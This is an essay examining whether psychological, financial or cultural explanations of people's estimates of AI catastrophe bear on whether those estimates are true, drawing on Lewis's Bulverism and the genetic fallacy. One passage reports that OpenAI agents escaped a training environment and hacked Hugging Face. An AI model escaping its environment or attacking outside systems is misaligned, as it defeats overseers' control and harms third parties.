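# Whether psychological explanations of AI doom or optimism bear on their truth

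## What it means to explain a belief about AI catastrophe by psychology

A psychological explanation of a belief attributes it to the believer's temperament, feelings or motives and leaves out their evidence. Such explanations are common in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Critics tell people who expect a catastrophe that their view comes from fear, trauma or a gloomy disposition, and tell people who expect none that they are hopeful or in denial. Usually the critics intend the explanation to count against the belief, or at least to excuse everyone else from taking it seriously. One can examine whether that inference is sound without first settling how dangerous AI is.

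People often express the belief as a number, their p(doom), which is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, remarks that everyone in the tech world and the communities around it has a different one. For years these figures circulated mostly among specialists. Then, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to), backed him. In a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade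 at more than 10 per cent.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has published two estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander (2023) settled on "probably around 33%", while admitting that he went back and forth more than he could justify. He gives his current estimate, 20 per cent, in *My AI Opinions*, a list of forecasts posted on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, part of a public exchange between the two men, gives Alexander's estimate as between one in five and one in three, which combines figures from posts written three years apart.

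A p(doom) figure depends on which outcomes it counts and over what period. Alexander's 20 per cent is the chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate the human population. If they do not, he sees a 30 per cent chance that humanity's potential suffers permanent damage some other way, for instance under a dictatorship that controls the AI. Someone with the same beliefs who counted both outcomes as doom would give a figure of 44 per cent (20, plus 30 per cent of the remaining 80). Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years. Two people can therefore give different figures while agreeing about AI, so it is worth checking that their figures measure the same thing before explaining the difference by their psychology.

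Suppose two invented people, Ana and Ben, estimate the probability of AI doom by 2100, or p(doom), and mean the same thing by doom. Ana, who is anxious by temperament, says 30 per cent, and Ben, who is cheerful by temperament, says 1 per cent. Calling Ana a pessimist about AI and Ben an optimist means only that her p(doom) is high and his is low, so a cheerful person can also be a pessimist in this sense.

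### Why nobody can score the number

Forecasters usually earn trust through their track record. Someone who says "30 per cent chance of rain" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about 30 of them. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) over many forecasts. Lower scores are better.

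If the year 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.0001, which makes Ben look like a far better forecaster. But the century could have passed safely because the risk was always tiny, or because humanity survived a 30 per cent risk, as it would seven times in ten. We can't tell which from one outcome. If humanity does die out, Ana's score is better, but nobody will be alive to calculate it. Forecasters also have less incentive to be accurate, since, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes, nobody can collect a payment or a trophy for having foreseen the end of the world.

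A good record on other questions would not help Ana or Ben much, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections would persuade almost nobody that aliens will land within a year, because skill at forecasting elections has no evident bearing on that question. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a statistical difficulty. In their example, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, but G never states a probability below 1 per cent and so overstates every rarer risk, some of them enormously. They calculate that F and G would each have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before F could be 95 per cent sure of having the better Brier score.

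That figure depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation gives a figure closer to a hundred thousand. No human forecaster answers that many questions, so a habit of inflating small risks could still go undetected in an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe can't use the methods that make other risk estimates credible. Insurers count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technology and government. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only their own judgement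 to rely on.

This leaves out object-level arguments (arguments about AI itself), which can move a reasonable person's estimate up or down even when they don't fix an exact figure. Alexander gave several pages of them with his estimate of 33 per cent. They depended largely on whether AI systems good enough to help solve the alignment problem will arrive before systems able to kill everyone, and whether the helpful ones might be waiting for a chance to turn against us. A reader can assess these arguments without knowing anything about Alexander. His estimate is still a judgement, but "feelings" is an odd word for what produced it.

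*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring as a substitute for the missing score. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, which gives them a reason to think carefully about questions whose answers nobody will live to see. But it cannot detect an error that everyone shares, because forecasters who all think like Ana, or all like Ben, would predict one another very well.

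Debate has not closed the gap either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament that included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments over four months, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much. The median AI expert ended with a 3 per cent probability of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 per cent.

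So a critic who wants to know whether to trust Ana's 30 per cent has no record to check, and may well doubt that more argument will help. The critic can still form an opinion of Ana herself. That takes much less time than assessing the arguments about AI, which must be part of the appeal of explaining her belief by psychology.

### Temperament, money and culture

Temperament is a lasting tendency to feel and judge in a certain way, such as anxiously or cheerfully. People who explain a belief by temperament normally accept that the speaker is sincere. They might accept that Ana thinks the risk is 30 per cent, but suggest that she thinks so more because she is anxious than because of anything she has learned about AI. A psychological explanation can also cite feelings and motives that influence what someone sincerely believes, such as dread or a wish for reassurance.

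Financial motives raise a separate question, because people with money at stake may say things they do not believe. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at two trillion dollars, for calculated "fear marketing". On the other side, Singal points out that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic over AI. These charges may be right or wrong, but the evidence for them is a person's shareholdings and incentives, not how anxious the person is.

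A cultural worldview, by contrast, is a set of assumptions that a whole community shares, whatever its members' temperaments. The computer scientist Cal Newport, as Singal quotes him, attributes some AI leaders' apocalyptic talk to the way "Rationalists", members of a movement devoted to clearer thinking, always discuss AI. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that reporters hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and himself traces them to an AI industry that has long cultivated a myth of its own genius. In practice the kinds overlap, since an anxious person may join an anxious community and later draw a salary from it. But they still need different evidence. Showing that Ana moves in circles where everyone says 30 per cent does not show that she is anxious.

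Some supposed explanations do not explain the belief. Singal describes a "Weirdo Argument", that warnings about AI can be discounted because many of the people who give them are odd and live unconventionally. Oddness would explain Ana's estimate of 30 per cent only if being odd had somehow led her to it, and people who make the argument seldom say how it would.

### Three conclusions

Suppose Ana's estimate is 30 per cent because she is anxious. A critic might draw any of three conclusions from this.

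1. The claim is false: AI does not pose the serious danger that Ana believes it poses.
2. Ana's estimate gives a listener little evidence about the danger.
3. Ana herself should be less confident of her estimate.

People who offer psychological explanations rarely say which of these they have in mind, and they can easily establish the second and then talk as if they had established the first. C. S. Lewis's word "Bulverism" covers the related habit of assuming that someone is wrong and going straight on to explain how they came to be wrong. Philosophers keep the two conclusions separate by distinguishing two kinds of defeater, meaning information that takes away one's justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite of the belief, while an undercutting defeater removes the belief's support without supporting its opposite.

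A driver might believe that her tank is nearly empty because the fuel gauge reads empty. If she pours in a full can of petrol, she has a rebutting defeater, which is a good reason to think the tank is not nearly empty. If instead a mechanic tells her that the needle has been stuck at empty for a month, she has an undercutting defeater. She can no longer rely on the gauge, but she has not learned that the tank has more petrol in it, so she has to go back to whatever else she knows. If she last filled up four hundred miles ago, her original belief was probably right, even though the gauge was not good evidence for it.

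Ana's anxiety, if it matters at all, works like the stuck needle. In the strongest case against her, she would have said 30 per cent whether AI's makers had it well under control or were about to lose control of it. A listener then learns nothing about AI from her figure, and conclusion 2 holds without qualification. If Ana discovers this about herself, she has lost her reason for the figure, and conclusion 3 holds too. Neither conclusion changes how dangerous AI is. To reach conclusion 1, the critic needs a rebutting defeater, such as good evidence that advanced AI systems will stay under human control. That would be an object-level argument that doesn't depend on Ana's psychology.

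Suppose that Ben's cheerfulness likewise fully explains his belief that AI poses no serious danger. If such an explanation were enough to make a belief false, both his belief and Ana's would be false. But Ana believes that there is a serious danger and Ben believes that there is not, and these beliefs cannot both be false, so explaining a belief this way is not enough to make it false.

The critic might add the premise that alarms raised by anxious people mostly turn out to be false. That would make Ana's claim improbable, but only if the premise held for alarms of this sort. To show that it does, the critic would need a track record, and there is none for human extinction. The critic turned to Ana's character because this record was missing, and its absence also blocks the most obvious way to argue from her character to a conclusion about AI.

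One of conclusions 2 and 3 can also be true without the other. A stranger who knows only Ana's number and that she is anxious may reasonably learn little from the number. But Ana may have spent two years on the arguments and be able to defend each step. She would then have grounds the stranger has never seen, so how much weight the stranger should give the number is a poor guide to how much she should give it.

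People sometimes apply Conclusion 3 to themselves. Alexander thinks the prospect of an international pause in AI development should lower his 20 per cent estimate a little, but he leaves it unchanged. In *My AI Opinions*, he concedes that this might be "over-attachment to a certain number", one that sounds neither too high nor too low. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Alexander's 2023 post listed at 2 per cent, questions his own relative optimism in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He asks whether he is just an academic conformist, afraid to endorse anything that sounds weird. He takes the possibility seriously, but notes that he has published opinions much more likely to get him into trouble than a fear of AI would be.

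Aaronson's check is sensible, but it tests only one explanation and leaves others, such as a cheerful nature, untested. It also isn't obvious what he should have done had he failed it. Becoming less confident in an estimate of 2 per cent doesn't give someone a reason to prefer 1 per cent or 10. People who learn only that their estimate has no basis have to go back to their other evidence, as the driver does, and that evidence may support a higher or lower figure. If they learn that their temperament pushes their estimates in a particular direction, they can correct for it.

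## Psychological explanations offered for high estimates

Most published explanations of high p(doom) figures cite ways of thinking that almost anyone might fall into, the habits of a community, or money, rather than one person's temperament, as in "Ana is anxious". Writers who offer these explanations differ in how much they say about AI itself. If a writer has already argued that the danger is small, the explanation of other people's alarm can be an afterthought. Otherwise, it is the only support offered for the view that the estimates are too high.

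### Imagination and history

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most general explanation in "Modern Worries", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that a single failure may be enough to cause a bad outcome, while a good one often needs many things to go well. This makes little difference over the next day, because bad outcomes are rare. But someone who thinks about the whole world over fifty years has far more possible failures to consider, so their fears outgrow their hopes. Learning more adds to these fears, because people can build worrying scenarios from each new technology, institution or cognitive bias they hear of. They can also worry about abstract categories without having a scenario in mind. Hanson considers fear of AI close to the most extreme example, because AI might affect everything that matters and all sorts of actors might influence it.

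Suppose a good future needs many independent things to go well, each with a 99 per cent chance. The chance that at least one fails is about 10 per cent if there are ten of them and about 63 per cent if there are a hundred. If all hundred are real requirements, the 63 per cent estimate is correct. Hanson's mechanism therefore discredits an estimate only if people count failures that they can imagine but that could not happen, or forget the safeguards that would stop a failure from spreading. He hints at this when he observes that AI has so far done little concrete harm and that many of the worries lack a concrete scenario, though he does not say that AI is safe. His post supports the second of the three conclusions, that a listener learns little from the fears because people who think on this scale would have them anyway.

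Two readers of the post objected. One replied that the trillion-dollar race to build AI rests entirely on hopes. Hanson has apparently revised the sentence this reader quotes, adding a concession that investments reveal great hopes. He now claims only that most published words are about fears. The other reader cited the Hugging Face incident as a danger that was neither abstract nor unforeseen. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.

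A second explanation appeals to history. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026, lists dangers that many people expected to end civilisation: nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, global warming and, most recently, AI. Because civilisation has survived, it concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. On this account, people arrive at a high estimate partly because their society always expects some catastrophe, and at present it expects one from AI. The article says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the pattern, and it does not infer that AI is harmless. At most, its argument could establish that widespread belief in an AI catastrophe is weak evidence for one, since people would have believed in some catastrophe regardless.

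Palladium's history also fits badly with an explanation by temperament. There were presumably anxious people in 1780, but the magazine finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, and almost none in the late nineteenth century, when trains and electric light were changing daily life in the cities. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took no notice. The fear became popular only after the First World War had shown what industrial weapons could do. People reasoned, correctly in Palladium's view, that later weapons would be even more destructive, and went on to predict the end of civilisation. Some foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated its strategic effects. The first popular fear of technological apocalypse therefore began with evidence and was partly right.

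A critic might still treat the list as a record of five false alarms, counting the fear that followed the First World War. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for getting a probability out of a short record, adds one true alarm and one false one to the tally, which gives the sixth alarm a one-in-seven chance of being true. Nobody should adopt that as an estimate of the risk from AI, but it illustrates that five false alarms are weak grounds for lowering an estimate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. The list also could not have included an alarm that came true, because nobody would be left to publish it if one of these dangers had destroyed civilisation. Nuclear weapons and global warming are still with us, so those alarms have not yet been shown to be false.

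### Laboratories, money and stories

Nathan Hamiel, who writes the technology blog Perilous Tech, responds in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Hamiel describes Coxon as "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory", but the causes he gives for predictions of doom are ordinary rather than clinical. He argues that people who predict doom hear mostly from others who predict it, and that they are prone to audience capture, in which a speaker keeps producing whatever wins attention. He also argues that films about murderous robots make such a thing seem likely rather than just possible, even though the films include disasters because stories need something to go wrong.

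Hamiel finds Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent unsurprising because Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Hubinger may have thought AI was dangerous before he joined, since people who think so have a good reason to apply to an institute that studies the danger. His job there would then be a result of his belief rather than its cause.

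Hamiel draws the first conclusion, that the claim is false. He calls Coxon's prediction preposterous before explaining why anyone would make it, but he also gives reasons that have nothing to do with Coxon. He says the prediction relies on superintelligence, which does not exist, and on AI systems rapidly improving themselves, for which he sees no evidence. He complains that people who predict extinction never say how it would happen. In response to the familiar example of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything, including humans, into paperclips, he says somebody would notice the factory going wrong. To the fear that AI will manipulate people, he replies that people also find it easy to manipulate AI. He accepts that his own p(doom) is above zero if doom includes humanity losing power as well as dying out.

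The demand for details is the weakest of these arguments. An amateur can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. This reply works only if AI comes to outclass humans as the grandmaster outclasses the amateur, so it depends on whether Hamiel's doubts about superintelligence and self-improvement are right. Evidence from the laboratories can support or refute those doubts, regardless of what Coxon has done for a living.

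Hamiel's other explanation for the companies is that they welcome talk of extinction as a sales pitch, since AI that could wipe out humanity must be powerful, and powerful AI attracts investors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, had said much the same in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his letter for the 2024 Halloween issue of the newsletter The Batch. Despite its title, the letter is mostly about incentives. Ng says that AI companies have pushed for regulation that would burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly. He adds that entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to interest investors, and that alarm is an easy way to get publicity and lets companies and legislators present themselves as protecting the public. He also says that strict rules create customers for businesses that help AI developers comply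 with them.

Two of Ng's causes are psychological. He says he has seen people begin with mild warnings, receive some praise or attention, and become more alarmist. He also cites commitment and consistency bias, the feeling that one must stay consistent with what one has said before. This bias could keep people from revising an estimate they have announced, whether high or low, but it can't explain how they arrived at that estimate. It also doesn't stop everyone from revising. Scott Alexander's published figure has gone down since 2023, although his two estimates may not cover quite the same outcomes.

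Ng calls the dangers unrealistic and their basis closer to science fiction than science. He assumes this in his letter and asks why well-informed people think otherwise. But he acknowledges that the motives of any specific person are hard to guess, says he would rather argue about the merits of a policy, and writes that substantive arguments carry the most weight in the end. A reader who applies that standard would set aside most of the letter when deciding how dangerous AI is.

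Philip Ball's explanation is that the AI industry tells a myth about its own genius. He argues that the companies have drawn on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. In the myth, AI is the product of special genius, so it must be specially dangerous. Ball thinks the founders have told this story so successfully that they now seem to believe it. His charge therefore differs from Ng's and Hamiel's, since a person who believes the story isn't selling anything. He writes that the real answer to the founders' claims concerns the framing, not the probabilities. His main target is the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. That is a form of the second conclusion, and it would be reasonable if the builders' word were the only evidence available.

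Some of the people Ball mentions are hard to fit into an explanation that begins with the industry. Stephen Hawking was a physicist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Ball could answer that the companies exploited a fear they had not invented. But his explanation would then account for why the public was ready to listen in 2026 much better than for Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent.

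### Pinker and Alexander

In 2023 Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, discussed AI risk by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who published the exchange as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Pinker complained that people who discuss the existential threat from AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones until they have left experience and plausibility behind. He said the community shares this habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the Rationalist movement and of effective altruism, which applies similar principles to charity. He called it an occupational hazard of belonging to a community that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower. This passage reached more readers than the rest of the exchange because the economist Tyler Cowen featured it in the Marginal Revolution post *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, where he called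 Pinker harsh but said his own view was not far off.

Pinker and Hanson give nearly opposite accounts of how pessimists go wrong. Hanson thinks they are impressed by how many separate failures could each bring disaster, while Pinker thinks they forget that their scenario needs every one of its steps. If an argument has five steps and each is as likely as not given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 3 per cent. But ten independent arguments of that strength, any one of which would be enough for catastrophe, together give about 27 per cent. To defend such a figure, a pessimist needs to show that there really are several routes to disaster, and a critic needs to show that they are the same route described several times. That dispute is about the risks themselves, and its outcome doesn't depend on the community's opinion of its own intelligence.

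Pinker also objects to the substance of the discussions, saying among other things that they ignore evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology, the history of technology and AI as it actually is. A pessimist could answer these complaints with evidence from biology or history, but the remark about membership gives them nothing to rebut. That remark might persuade a listener that agreement among a hundred members is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent witnesses, which is a version of the second conclusion. But Pinker also treats the community's conclusions as implausible, and he needs his other complaints to support that.

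Psychologists infer a general factor of intelligence, known as *g*, from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Hanania suggested that years of ridiculous objections to *g* had primed people to see intelligence as something real that lies on one scale for animals, humans and machines. People who see intelligence this way will find it easy to imagine an AI far above us on that scale. His suggestion does not establish whether this view of intelligence is accurate, which Pinker and Alexander were debating three years later.

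Alexander and Pinker's public exchange began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander posted on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate. In a second post that day, he listed claims that he said Pinker had written or helped to spread: that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they are insensitive to people worried about nearer risks, that they are paranoid, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Nearly all of these claims are about the people who fear AI. The one about lifestyles is an example of the "Weirdo Argument", which Singal rejects, though he admits that his ties to effective altruism may bias him.

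Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that debates with an audience vote reward zingers and turn a complex question into a choice between two sides. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and said that he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him paranoid. He still considered most doom scenarios "preposterous", and added that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person.

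That distinction is sound. "Preposterous" can describe a scenario, whereas "paranoid" can only describe the people who believe in it, and Alexander's first post had blurred the two. However, Alexander had complained about remarks on a whole group, including other people's remarks that Pinker had boosted, so saying that Pinker never insulted Alexander doesn't answer the complaint. The letter's further defence, as Alexander summarises it, is that Pinker has mainly contributed reasonable arguments for thinking AI less dangerous, and it sets out four of them.

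According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard Psychologist", 2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker thinks that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. He also holds that careful safety engineering would help with these dangers and that talk of doom does not. Even if he is right, this is a claim about the effects of believing in doom, and it doesn't show that the belief is false.

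In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees that debates are a bad way to find the truth and says he proposed one because he considers Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He promises to address Pinker's four arguments first and his honour afterwards. In the first argument, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

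Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for expecting progress to stop just short of the human level. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark, as well as studies that found something like *g* in rats and primates. He also recalls a spoof paper which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because things can be large in many different ways, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

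If Alexander is right about the single factor, a scale of intelligence may be accurate even if people were primed to put AI on it, as Hanania suspected. The research does not show how far up the scale AI will go, or that a system near the top would want to hurt anyone. It also does not answer Pinker's point about experiments, since a very intelligent system might still have to wait for their results.

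Part of Alexander's answer is about Pinker himself, who Alexander says has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much further than it had at the time. In 2022 the two took opposite sides on whether larger models would stop failing at sums such as two trophies plus one, and GPT-4 later did them easily. This argument is about a person, but it isn't a psychological explanation, because Alexander compares Pinker's forecasts with the results and needs no theory of why Pinker made them. The record bears most directly on Pinker's next forecast of what AI will be able to do, and much less on whether a capable AI would kill anyone.

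In November Pinker replied with a long essay whose first part is titled "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had said he would like to ask Pinker on a stage after each sentence of Pinker's writing. That part opens with "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker jokes that 2027, which the scenario's writers had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he adds that their median dates were somewhat later. The joke is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. But it is about a forecast, and readers can check it against the scenario without judging Alexander's character.

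The two men quarrelled over remarks about people and then argued mainly about AI. Pinker tells Alexander that he is taking criticism of ideas personally. If that is true, it helps to explain why Alexander wanted a debate, but it has no bearing on his 20 per cent estimate.

### Which explanations single out individuals

Only the word "paranoid" here attributes a high estimate to someone's temperament. The claim that trauma lies behind such estimates, which has caused a dispute on the forum LessWrong, is also about individuals' psychology. Such explanations apply to some people and not others, so a critic could use one to discount Ana's estimate of 30 per cent but not Ben's of 1 per cent. The critic would need evidence about Ana, or at least evidence that anxious people generally give higher estimates.

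A larger group of explanations concerns reasoning in general. It includes Hanson's widening scope, Palladium's demand for apocalypses, Hamiel's films, Pinker's chains of assumptions, Hanania's single scale and Ng's consistency bias. Ben has seen the same films as Ana, lives in the same society and can think fifty years ahead as well as she can, so these causes can't explain why her estimate is thirty times his unless something made her more susceptible to them. If a critic says that Ana is anxious and therefore more affected by such films, the explanation becomes one about temperament and needs the same evidence as any other.

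Explanations that appeal to social bubbles and communities distinguish people by the company they keep, so a cheerful member of Ana's circle would be under the same influence as an anxious one.

Explanations based on incentives distinguish people by what they stand to gain, as in Ng's list, Hamiel's sales pitch and the commercial side of Ball's story. A chief executive who profits from alarm would lose that incentive if he sold his shares and changed jobs, whereas Ana would still be anxious after changing jobs.

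## The genetic fallacy and Bulverism: why a cause does not refute a claim

Suppose a critic can show, with good evidence, that anxiety accounts for Ana's 30 per cent. Her defenders will probably accuse the critic of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a claim is true or false merely from the origin of the belief in it. Or they will accuse the critic of Bulverism, a word from an essay by C. S. Lewis. Both charges are often fair, but they rule out less than the people who make them tend to think.

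### The form of the argument

Written out in full, the critic's argument is short.

1. Ana believes that AI poses a serious danger.
2. Her anxiety caused this belief.
3. Therefore AI does not pose a serious danger.

An argument form is invalid if even one argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. A man's fear of flying makes him sure, on every flight, that an engine is about to fail, and one day an engine does fail. His belief on that flight was true even though fear caused it, so the argument "fear caused this belief, so it is false" is invalid.

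Reference works usually trace the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. Mortimer Adler had used a similar phrase in *The Nation* in 1926, when he criticized Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* for committing "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout, which he described as substituting psychology for logic. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) says the term at first referred more narrowly to confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with its history. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) connects the term with Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone came to hold a belief, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. Ana's anxiety belongs to the context of discovery, and her arguments about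 AI belong to the context of justification.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a historical example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry brought this up when other countries considered their own bans. But the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and researchers would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

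Some textbooks apply the term "genetic fallacy" only to attacks on a belief, while others include attempts to support one by praising its origin. Klement imagines a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign donations. Her courage deserves applause, but it does not make her position correct. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak more freely about AI is a reason to think he is sincere, but he could still be wrong.

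According to Klement, a critic who concludes only that Ana's belief is *probably* false must still show that it came from an "anti-reliable" method, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. An unreliable method is not enough. Someone who settles yes-or-no questions with a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, will still be right half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy gives no reason to think the belief false. Klement considers anti-reliable methods rare, though he suggests that teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe may be using one.

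The frightened passenger meets this definition, since he is wrong on nearly every flight. But that is only because engines rarely fail. If they failed on every flight, the same fear would make him right every time. The other passengers can tell from the safety record of airliners that he is probably wrong, even if they don't know he is afraid, but Ana's critic has no such record.

### Ezekiel Bulver

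Lewis published a short version of his essay in the magazine *Time and Tide* in March 1941. According to a reader's note on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, Lewis read a longer version to the Socratic Club, an Oxford society, in February 1944, and it appeared in print that June. Lewis's posthumous collection *God in the Dock* reprints the longer version.

Lewis uses the name "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining the error instead of refuting the claim. He says he had met it so often in the previous fifteen years that he had to invent a name for it. The name comes from an imaginary character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver immediately concludes that you don't need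 to refute anybody. If you assume that your opponent is wrong and explain the error, "the world will be at your feet".

A Bulverist assumes without argument that someone is wrong, then distracts from the missing argument by explaining what led the person to the supposed mistake. This differs slightly from the genetic fallacy, in which someone infers from a belief's cause that the belief is false, because a Bulverist need not infer this from anything. The explanation may even be correct, as it often is when someone really has made a mistake, but the Bulverist hasn't shown that there is one.

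Lewis shows why that demonstration has to come first by imagining that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Someone who suspects him of wishful thinking can't settle the matter by studying his psychology and has to check the sum. His wishes are relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help to explain why he is so bad at it. Showing that a belief agrees with the thinker's wishes doesn't refute it, because some of the things people would like to believe must be true.

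Lewis's main targets were Freudians, who explained beliefs by psychological complexes, and Marxists, who explained them by economic class. If a hundred people thought Elizabeth I a great queen, the Freudian would say this was because they all had a mother-complex. If they thought freedom a good thing, the Marxist would say this was because they were all bourgeois and profited from it. Lewis asks whether all thoughts are "tainted" in this way or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue.

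Lewis argues that if all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue as well. If the taint does not make them untrue, it does not make anyone else's beliefs untrue either. The only other possibility is that only some thoughts are tainted, which, Lewis remarks, every sane person has always believed. But then someone has to find out which ones, and Lewis thinks the only way is to check the arguments.

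If a critic says that every p(doom) is just temperament, the critic's own estimate would be temperament too, and nobody would have a reason to prefer it to Ana's. If only some estimates come from temperament, the critic has to explain why Ana's is one of them, and pointing out that it is high assumes what the critic set out to show. Lewis calls Bulverism "a truly democratic game" because everyone can play. He has heard people dismiss Christianity on the grounds that comfortable parsons wanted poor workers to expect their reward in another world. He can answer that modern people want to believe that nothing eternal stands behind the morality they are rejecting. Both motives may be real, but neither bears on whether Christianity is true.

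Lewis distinguishes causes, which are mindless events that can produce many things besides beliefs, from reasons, which are a special kind of cause that comes from axioms and inferences and affects only beliefs. The Bulverist tries to show that other people have causes and no reasons, while "we" have reasons and no causes. But most people have both. Ana's anxiety may have led her to read about AI, and the arguments she found could still be good. Even Bulver's mother could have been right about the cause. If her husband's school taught geometry only to boys, he made his claim about triangles because he was a man, but he also knew the proof.

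Lewis concedes more to the critic than people who quote him usually notice. He says that a belief is worthless if causes can fully explain it. So he would agree that Ana's belief was worthless if anxiety fully explained it, though it could still be true by luck. He then argues from this that thought cannot be a natural event, a conclusion that few people who complain of Bulverism would want to defend.

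The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found a gap in Lewis's version of this argument against naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond nature. According to *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013), she objected that although some non-rational causes produce bad beliefs, it does not follow that all of them do. We know which causes are bad only because we have seen the beliefs they produce. Light striking the eye, for example, is a non-rational cause, yet it is an excellent source of beliefs about where objects are. If Anscombe is right, a belief is not worthless just because anxiety caused it, and we have to find out how well anxious people judge.

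### "Since they are not"

James A. Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives an unusually plain example of Bulverism in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He writes of people who warn that AI threatens humanity: "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". He asks instead why they make such charges at all.

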